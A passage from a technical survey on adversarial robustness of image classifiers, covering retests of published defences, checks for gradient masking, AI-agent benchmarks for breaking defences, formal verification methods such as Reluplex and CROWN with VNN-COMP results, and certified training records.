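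*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also found lower accuracy than originally claimed for both DiffPure and a similar defence, GDMP. It warns that the version of AutoAttack meant for randomized networks is sometimes weaker than the standard version. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review combined with a testing tool, reports that Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that these defences collapse when attacked with correctly computed gradients, even if the classifier takes a majority vote over several purified copies. If so, the 45.83% figure is still too high.

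### The case of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) reported 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. Adding some adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%. The 78% would still be above the highest RobustBench result.

Their network receives four copies of each image, at resolutions from 32 pixels across down to 4, each with random noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour. It also makes predictions from its intermediate layers, because an attack that turns "dog" into "car" at the last layer leaves most of the intermediate predictions at "dog". A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions in three steps:

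1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that no layer dominates.
2. Subtract each class's highest score across the layers, so that no class wins because of one outlier.
3. Take the median score for each class, or the k-th highest.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also found that attacks on the network produced changes that people could interpret, such as visible features of the target class. They hypothesized that a network with this property will be robust.

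In November 2024, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that an adaptive attack reduced the defense's accuracy to nearly zero. But their code, which ran PGD for up to 20 rounds, mistakenly enforced the limit of 8/255 in each round relative to the previous round's output rather than the original image. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reran the code and measured a change of about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three. After 20 rounds, the change could reach 160/255, enough to overwhelm the image. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the bug and fixed it. Their corrected attack reduced accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

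Fort objected that the retest had used a weaker demonstration version of the defence. A version that used all 54 layers of a larger network kept a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under Fort's own attack, correctly limited to 8/255. This is better than 14%, but Fort claims only "non-trivial" robustness and no longer argues for 48%.

The note also suggests that some successful attacks change what the image shows. Fort showed a lecture audience two attacked images with a short list of possible labels, and most people agreed with the network that a house was a road and that a sea was a mountain. Two selected images can't show how often this happens. In the much larger check by Bartoldson and colleagues, excluding invalid images raised the record network's accuracy by about six points, so this effect is unlikely to explain a fall of 34 points.

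The defence therefore has some robustness, but far less than claimed, and AutoAttack did not reveal this. The case also counts against the hypothesis that interpretable attacks indicate a robust network. The bug shows that retests can be wrong too, although their errors are easier to find because anyone who has the attacked images can measure how far they are from the originals.

### Checks that expose a weak test

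Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of misleading gradients. The first five checks below test for these signs, and the other three come from the later retests.

- Make ε very large. Accuracy should fall to zero, because the attacker can now replace the image. The inventors of the error-correcting defence reported nearly 40% at ε = 0.5 and took the shape of the curve as evidence of real robustness. But with ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey. The classifier must give all of these the same label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%.
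- Increase ε moderately. Accuracy should fall clearly.
- Compare one gradient step with many. If the single step finds more errors, the longer search is getting stuck.
- Try attacks that do not use the network's gradients. They should do worse. Adversarial images made against a different network reduced the adversarially trained thermometer network to 67%, when the direct attack had left it at 80%.
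- Try 100,000 or more random changes within ε. They shouldn't find errors that the gradient attack missed.
- Add rounds and restarts until accuracy stops falling.
- For a randomized defence, average the gradient over more draws until the result settles.
- Measure the final change against the original image.

Passing the checks for misleading gradients is much weaker evidence than failing them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that add random noise inside the network. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, they argue that the five warning signs do not cover every case of misleading gradients and so should not be treated as a sufficient test.

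### What has held up

Tramèr and colleagues chose their 13 defences to cover a variety of ideas, not at random, so the failure of all 13 does not establish the failure rate of defences in general. The 2018 study is less open to the suspicion that retesters choose easy targets, because it included every defence at the conference that met its criteria. Talluri reports that when AutoAttack's inventors retested more than 50 defended networks, they found lower accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

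The two defences that survived in 2018 were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack for the network of Mądry and colleagues, which matches the original claim. For the other network, the original claim was only 16% at ε = 0.015, and the retest found 15%. Croce and colleagues note that the networks of Mądry and colleagues and the original TRADES networks have since been thoroughly evaluated many times, because people routinely try new attacks on them. This is the best record of any empirical defence, and it suggests that adversarial training provides real but limited robustness.

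Adversarial training alone doesn't make a robustness figure reliable, so each trained network still needs its own test. Talluri cites 2025 work by Li and colleagues in which TRADES, an adversarial training method, produced misleading gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and penalty weight.

### Retests by AI agents

Good retests have been rare because they take expert time. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this work a language model can do unaided. They searched more than 600,000 papers and found 211 distinct defences with public code. Most of the code wouldn't run even after a few hours of effort, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 published defences that a self-study course had rewritten to be short and easy to analyse.

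An agent received the code, an ε and 1,000 images, and succeeded if it reduced accuracy to below half of the clean accuracy. The best agent on the 51 real implementations used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and defeated 11 of them, or 21%. It got the defended network to run properly in 31 cases and obtained gradients in 22. A single gradient step worked in 13, and a full PGD attack in 11. Claude 3.5 Sonnet defeated 18 of the 24 course exercises, or 75%, but only 6 of the real implementations.

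The gap suggests that messy code was a bigger obstacle than the defences themselves. No model defeated any of the 16 implementations that used an outdated version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions missing from that version. These results are for models from early 2025, and newer agents that handle old code better would probably defeat more. The score can't reach 100%, though, because a network with 87% clean accuracy and 46% true robust accuracy would count as undefeated even against a perfect attack.

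The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model, so there is little excuse for publishing a new defence without first trying an agent on it. The inventors would need to explain any successful attack before claiming robustness. A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works, because the best agent failed on 40 of the 51 defences and in 20 of those cases never got the network running. Carlini and colleagues caution that a successful attack doesn't definitively break the published method, because their setup may have used poor settings or a simplified version.

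## Proofs about a trained network

When attacks on an image fail, a verifier can sometimes prove that no allowed change to the image alters the network's answer. It analyses the network with its weights fixed, so a proof holds however the network was trained. Some training methods, though, make proofs much easier to find.

### Turning a property into a constraint problem

Suppose a network correctly gives an image x the label y. For each wrong label y′, Maleki and Adibi define the worst-case margin as the largest value, over all images x′ within ε of x, of

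(score of y′ on x′) − (score of y on x′)

If this value is negative for every wrong label, no change within ε can alter the answer. With ten classes, this requires solving nine maximisation problems for each image.

The verifier writes each problem as a list of constraints. An ℓ∞ ball becomes a lower and an upper limit on every pixel value, and the weighted sums in each layer become linear equations. The difficulty comes from the activation function between layers, usually ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

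The verifier then adds the opposite of the property being verified, such as "some wrong label scores at least as high as y". Any solution to all the constraints is a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. If there is no solution, the property holds. The same method works for properties that don't involve small changes to an input, such as "whenever the inputs lie in this range, the output stays below 5".

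A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. An unsound verifier can't support a guarantee, and rounding errors or bugs can make a verifier unsound in practice. Incompleteness does less harm, because an incomplete verifier returns "unknown" on some true properties. Complete verifiers also return "unknown" when they run out of time.

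A very small network is enough to compare the main methods:

y = 1.2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

The task is to prove that y is always positive. One of the two ReLUs is always zero, so y equals 1.2 − |x|, and its smallest value is 0.2. A verifier has to prove this with a general method that also works on networks nobody can simplify by hand.

### Exact solvers

A ReLU passes on a positive input and outputs zero for a negative one. If we fix which of these two cases applies to each ReLU, the network becomes linear, and a standard linear programming solver can quickly decide whether a counterexample exists. But n ReLUs can have up to 2^n combinations of cases, or about 10^90 for 300 ReLUs. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as the reason that general-purpose solvers could only handle small networks. Verification is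 NP-hard, so we shouldn't expect any verifier to be fast on every network.

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues reduced the number of cases to check. Their solver is an SMT solver, which decides whether a formula that mixes logic and arithmetic has a solution. It extends the simplex algorithm, a method for linear programming. *DeepSafe* (2017) describes Reluplex as sound and complete, and says it solves the linear constraints eagerly and the ReLU constraints lazily. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the solver lets a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and repairs the inconsistencies as it goes. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to, and many ReLUs never need a split.

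In the example, let a stand for ReLU(x) and b for ReLU(−x). A counterexample needs y ≤ 0, so a + b must be at least 1.2. The solver might first try x = 0, a = 1 and b = 0.2, which satisfies the linear constraints. But ReLU(0) is 0, so both a and b are wrong, and correcting them breaks the requirement on their sum. The solver eventually splits on the sign of x:

- If x ≥ 0, then a = x and b = 0, so x would have to be at least 1.2.
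- If x ≤ 0, then a = 0 and b = −x, so x would have to be at most −1.2.

Both are outside the allowed range, so there is no counterexample.

Mixed-integer programming (MIP) describes the two cases with a variable s that must be either 0 or 1. For ReLU(x) in the example, the constraints are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ s, a ≤ x + 1 − s

Setting s = 1 forces a = x, and setting s = 0 forces a = 0. A MIP solver can also minimise y, which gives the exact answer of 0.2 rather than just a yes or no. But it becomes slow on large networks. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) used a two-layer MNIST network instead of a four-layer one to get exact output ranges as a reference for its own method, because MIP scaled poorly.

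### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation requires the least computation of these methods, but it is inexact. It uses the range of each input to calculate a range for every value in the first layer, then uses those ranges to calculate the next layer's, and so on to the output. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

In the example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1. The lowest value of y that these ranges allow is 1.2 − 1 − 1 = −0.8, so the method can't prove that y is positive. The bound is sound, since y never goes below −0.8, but it is too loose because the method treats the two ReLUs as independent, when in fact they depend on the same x and can't both equal 1.

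Interval bounds usually get looser with depth, because each layer's ranges include combinations of values that can't occur together. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two ReLUs each. Its true output range is −33 to 18.9, but interval bounds give −56 to 32.

### Linear bounds

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each value depends on the input. If a ReLU's input z can be anywhere from a negative number l to a positive number u, the ReLU's output lies on or below the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

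ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The ReLU also lies on or above the line αz for any slope α from 0 to 1. If z can't change sign, the ReLU is linear and needs no approximation.

In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel when these upper bounds are added, leaving a sum of 1. So y ≥ 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, which proves the property, and this bound is exact. The MIP constraints give the same upper bound on ReLU(x) if s may take any value between 0 and 1, because adding a ≤ s to a ≤ x + 1 − s gives 2a ≤ x + 1.

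CROWN and its successors apply this idea to whole networks. To find a lower bound on an output f, CROWN takes these steps:

1. Find a range for the input of every ReLU, for example with interval bounds.
2. Start at the output and work backwards. Replace each ReLU with its upper line if it has a negative effect on the output, and with its lower line if it has a positive effect.
3. Multiply through the weights of each layer until only a linear function of the network's input remains, so that f(x) ≥ w·x + c.
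4. Calculate the smallest value of that function. On an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x₀, this is w·x₀ + c − ε × (the sum of the absolute values of w).

On the network that Marzari and colleagues work through, CROWN gives a range of −42 to 24.3, which is much better than −56 to 32 but still wider than the true range. If we added 40 to the network's output, its true minimum would be 7, so the output would always be positive. But CROWN's lower bound would be −2, so the verifier would have to return "unknown".

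α-CROWN tightens the bound by using gradients to search for the best slopes, since every slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound. Semidefinite programming uses a richer kind of constraint and often gives tighter bounds, but Maleki and Adibi note that the computation it requires limits its use on deeper networks.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound uses these fast bounds to build a complete verifier. The verifier first tries to prove the property for the whole region. If the bound is too loose, the verifier splits the problem into two smaller ones and tries again on each. It stops when it has proved every part or found a counterexample.

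If we split the example at x = 0, both ReLUs become linear on each side. Then y is 1.2 − x on the right and 1.2 + x on the left, so the minimum is 0.2 on both sides. Even interval bounds now give this minimum. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so y ≥ 0.2.

A verifier can split either the range of an input or the two cases of a ReLU. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 parts, but halving all 3,072 inputs of a small colour image gives 2^3,072. Verifiers for image networks therefore mostly split ReLUs, and they split only the unstable ones, whose input could have either sign. A larger ε makes more ReLUs unstable, which is a big part of why large regions are hard to verify.

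The best current verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these methods. It searches for slopes as α-CROWN does, includes the ReLU splits directly in its linear bounds, and handles many parts in parallel on a GPU. For some smaller networks it also uses MIP. Verifiers usually run an attack such as PGD as well, because finding a counterexample quickly can save minutes of searching for a proof that doesn't exist.

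The difficulty of a proof also depends on how the network is written. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network to have more unstable ReLUs while computing exactly the same function. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 120 problems that include networks rewritten in this way. The two best verifiers solved all 120, but another that combines bounds with branch and bound solved only 68%. A proof may therefore fail because of how the network is written rather than how it behaves.

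### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known test case for verifiers is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype uses 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Each network's five inputs describe the positions, directions and speeds of the aircraft and an intruder. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

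Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the networks to satisfy. Property 3, for example, concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching, and requires that "clear of conflict" doesn't have the lowest score, which would make it the most recommended option. Property 2 concerns a distant and much slower intruder, and requires that "clear of conflict" doesn't have the highest score, which would make it the least recommended. These properties cover wide ranges of situations rather than small balls around recorded examples, so a proof rules out even violations that test flights missed.

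Reluplex proved some of the properties and refuted others, on networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. Its checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 checks, and three verifiers solved them all, finding 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The winner usually needed less than three seconds per check, but took 12.9 seconds to check property 2 on one network, which was one of the hardest cases. Better algorithms account for much of the speedup, but the new verifiers also run on GPUs.

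The individual results show which properties hold:

| Property | Networks checked | Holds | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 2 | 45 | 6 | 39 |
| 3 | 45 | 42 | 3 |
| 4 | 45 | 42 | 3 |
| 5, 6, 9, 10 | 1 each | 4 | 0 |
| 7, 8 | 1 each | 0 | 2 |

Not all of these failures are dangerous. A violation of property 2 means the system advises an unnecessary turn when the intruder is far away. The competition also checks the first four properties on every network, whereas the original study applied them more selectively. That matters because if two aircraft are at very different altitudes, "clear of conflict" may be the right advice even with an intruder straight ahead. A counterexample shows that the network violates the property as written, and an engineer must then decide whether the network or the property is wrong. Even a full set of proofs covers only individual pieces of advice,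 but whether the aircraft stay apart depends on the whole flight.

### The annual verification competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for running out of time. Every benchmark has the same weight in the final score, however many problems it contains. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same scoring and time rules for the previous year.

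| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools ranked | 7 | 13 |
| Regular benchmarks | 16 | 24 |
| Extended benchmarks | 9 | 6 |
| First | α,β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN |
| Second | NeuralSAT | Vibecheck |
| Third | PyRAT | PyRAT |

Vibecheck was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. In the regular track, it scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344 and gave no wrong answers. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025, fell to fourth.

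The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 92%. But nearly a third of the problems come from one benchmark of tiny sentence classifiers, on which both tools solved every problem. Excluding that benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 91%. It also solved all 245 problems in the extended track.

These shares don't measure how robust the networks are, because the people who propose benchmarks often remove easy problems and sometimes remove those with known counterexamples. They also don't measure progress from year to year, because the benchmarks change. One idea Ladner and colleagues list for future competitions is a fixed set of problems for tracking progress.

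The next table gives the winner's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Weights | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
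| TinyImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The time limit was 20 seconds per problem for the sentence classifiers, 100 seconds for the vision transformers and the ResNets (convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers), and 20 minutes on average for VGG-16.

A baseline tool called SuperSimple shows how much branch and bound contributes. It runs PGD, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. The comparison exaggerates the effect of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and produced results on fewer benchmarks, and because several benchmarks exclude images that CROWN can verify easily. Still, finding counterexamples seems to require much simpler methods than finding proofs.

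### Transformers and other hard cases

A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many weights as VGG-16, but α,β-CROWN solved only 61.5% of their verification problems. Attention, the central operation of a transformer, multiplies values together and divides by sums of exponentials, and both are harder to bound than a ReLU. The benchmark's designers had already simplified the networks to two or three layers with three attention heads each, and had replaced the usual normalisation step with an easier one. The allowed change to the input was only 1/255, and the networks classified about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

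Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This would be a large advance if the proofs are correct, but the competition can't easily check them. The benchmark's designers had removed every image on which 1,000 restarts of PGD found a counterexample, so a tool that wrongly declared everything proved would probably also have scored 100%. ACT solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 ResNet problems and gave 10 wrong answers on other benchmarks. 61.5% is the safer figure until someone independently confirms ACT's proofs.

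Some convolutional networks are also hard to verify, even when their training was meant to make proofs easier. Konstantin Kaulen at RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 5% of the images overall, and on 14.3% for the worst network, a wide one trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with ε = 2/255. The verifier proved that 60.3% of the test images were robust for that network, so its true robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%. A narrower version had lower clean accuracy but a higher certified accuracy of 66.0%, with 6.6% undecided, so these figures don't show which network is more robust. For the competition, Kaulen picked 60 problems from the six networks, deliberately including many hard ones, and the winner solved 63% of them.

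### How far proofs reach

The largest network in the competition with successful proofs is VGG-16, which has 138 million weights and 150,528 inputs. The 18 properties cover changes ranging from a single pixel to every value in the image. But Ladner and colleagues give no ε for these problems, so the result shows that the method can run on a network this large but doesn't show that VGG-16 withstands the 4/255 changes usual on ImageNet.

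The widest regions in the competition are for networks with few inputs. One benchmark contains 12 control problems in which the property has to hold at every point of the bounded state space. The networks have two to six inputs and only 1,000 to 4,000 weights. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples. Wide regions are also possible for larger networks. α,β-CROWN solved every problem about a family of specially structured networks that have up to 67 million weights but only two inputs.

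At the standard CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255, the best of Kaulen's networks has a certified accuracy of 35.5% and a clean accuracy of 57.2%. It is a seven-layer convolutional network trained to make its robustness easier to prove. The networks that best withstand attacks have an accuracy of about 75% at the same limit, but they have hundreds of millions of weights, and the competition includes no proofs about networks like them.

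It also doesn't include a proof about a whole language model. For the sentence classifiers, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proofs cover only the small classifier that reads those numbers. Each region is a box around the numbers for a sentence and a set of its rewordings. A new rewording may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

### Trading certainty for reach

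Marzari and colleagues get further by giving up some certainty. Linear bounds depend heavily on the range of each ReLU's input, and calculating those ranges exactly is generally infeasible. Their method, PT-LiRPA, estimates the ranges by running many random inputs from the region (350,000 in the main experiments) through the network. It records the smallest and largest value at each neuron, adds a safety margin, and then calculates linear bounds as usual.

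In their small example network, one second-layer neuron can reach at most 22, but interval bounds put its maximum at 28. The largest value among 10,000 samples was about 21.9, slightly too low, and the safety margin raised the estimate to about 22.3. Ranges estimated this way improved the lower bound on the network's output from −42 to −34.9, close to the true minimum of −33.

A classic result by Samuel Wilks gives a guarantee without a safety margin. The probability that at least a fraction R of the region has values above the lowest of n sampled values is 1 − R^n. So 4,603 samples are enough for 99% confidence that at most 0.1% of the region has values below the lowest sample. This guarantee covers only random inputs, not the worst case, so PT-LiRPA applies extreme value theory, using the gaps between the most extreme samples to estimate how far the true extreme lies beyond the sampled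 one. A network with m neurons has 2m such estimated bounds, so if each has a probability p of being wrong, the overall confidence is at least 1 − 2mp.

The table compares α,β-CROWN with and without PT-LiRPA on problems from the 2022 and 2023 competitions.

| Benchmark | Problems | Unsolved without | Unsolved with | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 3 | 45 | 0 | 0 | 26 s → 16 s |
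| Two-input networks | 32 | 0 | 0 | 90 s → 92 s |
| CIFAR-10, uneven brightness | 72 | 2 | 0 | 1,554 s → 409 s |
| TinyImageNet | 24 | 6 | 0 | 1,430 s → 426 s |

PT-LiRPA classified all eight of the previously unsolved problems as robust, with a stated confidence of at least 99%. These are the cases with no proof to compare against, so the experiment can't show whether the answers are right. The method's average certified radius was 1.6 to 3.6 times CROWN's on seven networks, with ten test images for each.

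The claimed 99% confidence is doubtful. For a network with 1,000 neurons, 99% overall confidence requires p to be at most 5 in a million. But when Marzari and colleagues varied p on an MNIST network, their bounds became looser than α-CROWN's once p fell below about 5 in a thousand. This is hard to reconcile with the large gains they report at 99% overall confidence. The calculation also assumes that the most extreme samples can be used to predict how the values behave beyond them, which would fail if there were a narrow spike that no sample hit. PT-LiRPA's answers are therefore better evidence of robustness than a failed attack, but they aren't proofs.

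SobolBox, one of the 2026 competition tools, relies on sampling even more. It samples the network's outputs, searches near the highest and lowest for violations of the property, and declares the property true if the range of outputs it has found excludes a violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. Given 21 problems about image-generating networks, it answered all of them and got two wrong. The sound verifiers α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each answered 20 correctly and left one unsolved.

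## Networks designed so that robustness is easy to prove

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in how easy it is to prove things about them. In the small example from the last section, interval bounds failed to show that y = 1.2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is positive for x between −1 and 1. Adding a third ReLU gives

y = 0.2 + ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))

This network has the same outputs on that range. But the outer ReLU's output can't go below zero, so interval bounds now give an output range of 0.2 to 1.2, which is exact and proves the property.

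There are two main ways to make a network's robustness easy to prove. Certified training keeps an ordinary design and includes robustness bounds in the training loss. The other approach restricts the layers so that the network can't magnify a change to its input by more than a known factor. So far, both have reduced accuracy on unaltered images.

### Why ordinary networks resist proof

Interval bound propagation describes the range of each value by a centre μ and a radius r. A layer with weights W and constants b changes them to

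μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W|r

where |W| replaces every weight with its absolute value. If a layer has 100 inputs and every weight is +0.1 or −0.1, the radius grows by a factor of 100 × 0.1 = 10. Six such layers make it a million times larger, ignoring the ReLUs. The true range is usually much narrower, but nothing in ordinary or adversarial training limits the growth of the radius.

Melis and colleagues adversarially trained a seven-layer convolutional network for each of five combinations of dataset and ε. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, accuracy under AutoAttack was 99.0%. But α,β-CROWN, given 1,000 seconds per image, couldn't prove robustness for any of the first ten images, on this network or any of the other four. Ten images is a small sample, but if proofs were easy to find, α,β-CROWN should have found some for a network that resisted nearly every attack.

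### Training on interval bounds

Certified training calculates interval bounds on the network's scores for each training image. It then computes the ordinary loss from the lower bound for the right label and the upper bound for each wrong label. The result is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and gradient descent reduces it like any other loss. Trainers usually start with ordinary training and then raise ε gradually from zero, because at full ε an untrained network's intervals are too wide to learn from.

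Interval bounds work badly for some functions. Durand (2025), in *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*, gives two examples. If x is between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0, because it again treats the two terms as independent. In the second example, a square is rotated by 45 degrees, and the smallest upright box around the resulting diamond is √2 times as wide as the square. Eight such rotations return every point to where it started, but if a new box is drawn after each rotation, the last one is 16 times as wide as the original square.

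Rewriting the network can help, as it did in the opening example, but the bounds may still be loose for some input ranges. For example, 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)) equals the absolute value |x| for x between −1 and 1, and interval bounds give its exact range over that whole interval. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, however, they give a range of 0 to 1, when the true range is 0 to 0.5.

No ReLU network can compute |x| with exact interval bounds on every range centred on zero. The upper bound on a sum is exact only if all its terms can reach their maximums at the same input. Since |x| is largest at both ends of the range, each term that matters would need to have the same extreme value at both ends. The same requirement applies to earlier layers and eventually to x itself, which cannot meet it because it has opposite values at the two ends. (A ReLU that is zero at both ends can avoid this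 problem on one range, as in the formula above, but not on every range.) Networks with tight interval bounds are therefore more constrained than ordinary ones, which probably explains part of their lower accuracy.

### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Networks trained on linear bounds have usually ended up with lower certified accuracy than those trained on interval bounds, even though linear bounds are tighter and should give a better estimate of the worst-case loss. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the loosest bounds being relatively smooth and continuous. A linear bound, unlike an interval bound, depends on which line the method draws below each ReLU. A common rule draws a flat line if the ReLU's input range is mostly negative and a sloping one if it is mostly positive. A small change in the weights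 can switch the line and make the bound jump, and the gradient doesn't reflect this jump.

Another reason, according to Melis and colleagues, is that training on interval bounds brings those bounds closer to the true ranges. A method that normally gives loose bounds can therefore give tight ones on a network trained with it.

The evidence for looser bounds depends on ε, though. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) searched for better settings for several training methods, with 300 trials per method on each benchmark. One of the methods, CROWN-IBP, uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the output, and can shift to pure intervals during training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, it reached 60.9% certified accuracy, compared with 56.0% for pure interval training. At 8/255, it was about a point worse, and its best settings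 used almost only intervals by the end of training.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

A network trained only on interval bounds gives up accuracy to guard against changes that can't happen, while one trained only on attacks is hard to verify. The best recent methods train on something in between. MTL-IBP simply takes a weighted average:

loss = (1 − α) × (loss under PGD) + α × (interval loss)

SABR uses PGD to find a damaging point, then calculates interval bounds for a small box around it instead of the whole ball. The smaller box gives narrower intervals in every later layer.

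These losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. A branch-and-bound verifier has to prove that after training. Training only has to make the network simple enough for the verifier to succeed, and a small interval term is often enough. Melis and colleagues tried values of α from 0.0005 to 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As α fell, accuracy rose on clean and attacked images. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then fell steeply.

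AD-CERT replaces the attack term with a term based on a "teacher", an adversarially trained network of the same design. The new network is trained to give an attacked image the same probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. If the teacher gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 9%, the ideal gap between the new network's raw scores for them is log(90/9), or about 2.3. Ordinary adversarial training, by contrast, always rewards a larger gap. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, also uses an adversarially trained teacher, but it matches the values just before the last layer instead of the final probabilities.

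### The records for ℓ∞ changes

The table gives clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first four rows are from Kaulen and colleagues, who found many settings for each method, so each pair of accuracies is one of several possible compromises. The last row is from Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, and the rows in between are from Melis and colleagues.

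| Method | 2/255: clean / certified | 8/255: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds only | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| SABR | 81.96% / 64.11% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% |
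| SortNet, 10 million synthetic images | – | 54.75% / 41.78% |

At 2/255, AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in the table, though one of the networks that Kaulen prepared for the 2026 verification competition did slightly better, at 66.0%. SABR's certified accuracy is about a point lower than AD-CERT's, but its clean accuracy is almost three points higher, so whether SABR or AD-CERT is better depends on how often attacks happen.

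SortNet has apparently held the record at ε = 8/255 since 2023. Its neurons are based on ℓ∞ distances rather than ReLUs, so changing every pixel value by up to ε can't move any score by more than ε. If the top score leads by more than 2ε, the answer is certified. Altstidl and colleagues added synthetic images to the training data, which helped most when they also removed dropout, a technique for preventing overfitting.

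ReLU networks have hardly improved at 8/255. Pure interval training, the oldest method in the table, is within half a point of AD-CERT when properly tuned, and Kaulen and colleagues saw results vary by about that much when they repeated training with different random seeds. Tuning can also matter more than the choice of method. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, their retuned MTL-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 30.7%, while the newer AD-CERT reached 28.2% with almost the same clean accuracy.

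All of these figures may be slightly too high for new images, because researchers commonly choose their settings using the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate validation images, the results on CIFAR-10 were nearly always worse. Some of that drop may have occurred because they took the validation images from the training set, which left fewer images to train on.

### The Lipschitz certificate

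The Lipschitz constant of a network is the most by which it can magnify a change in its input. If F(x) is the list of scores for input x, then a network with constant L satisfies

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

for every x and every δ. Here both lengths are Euclidean.

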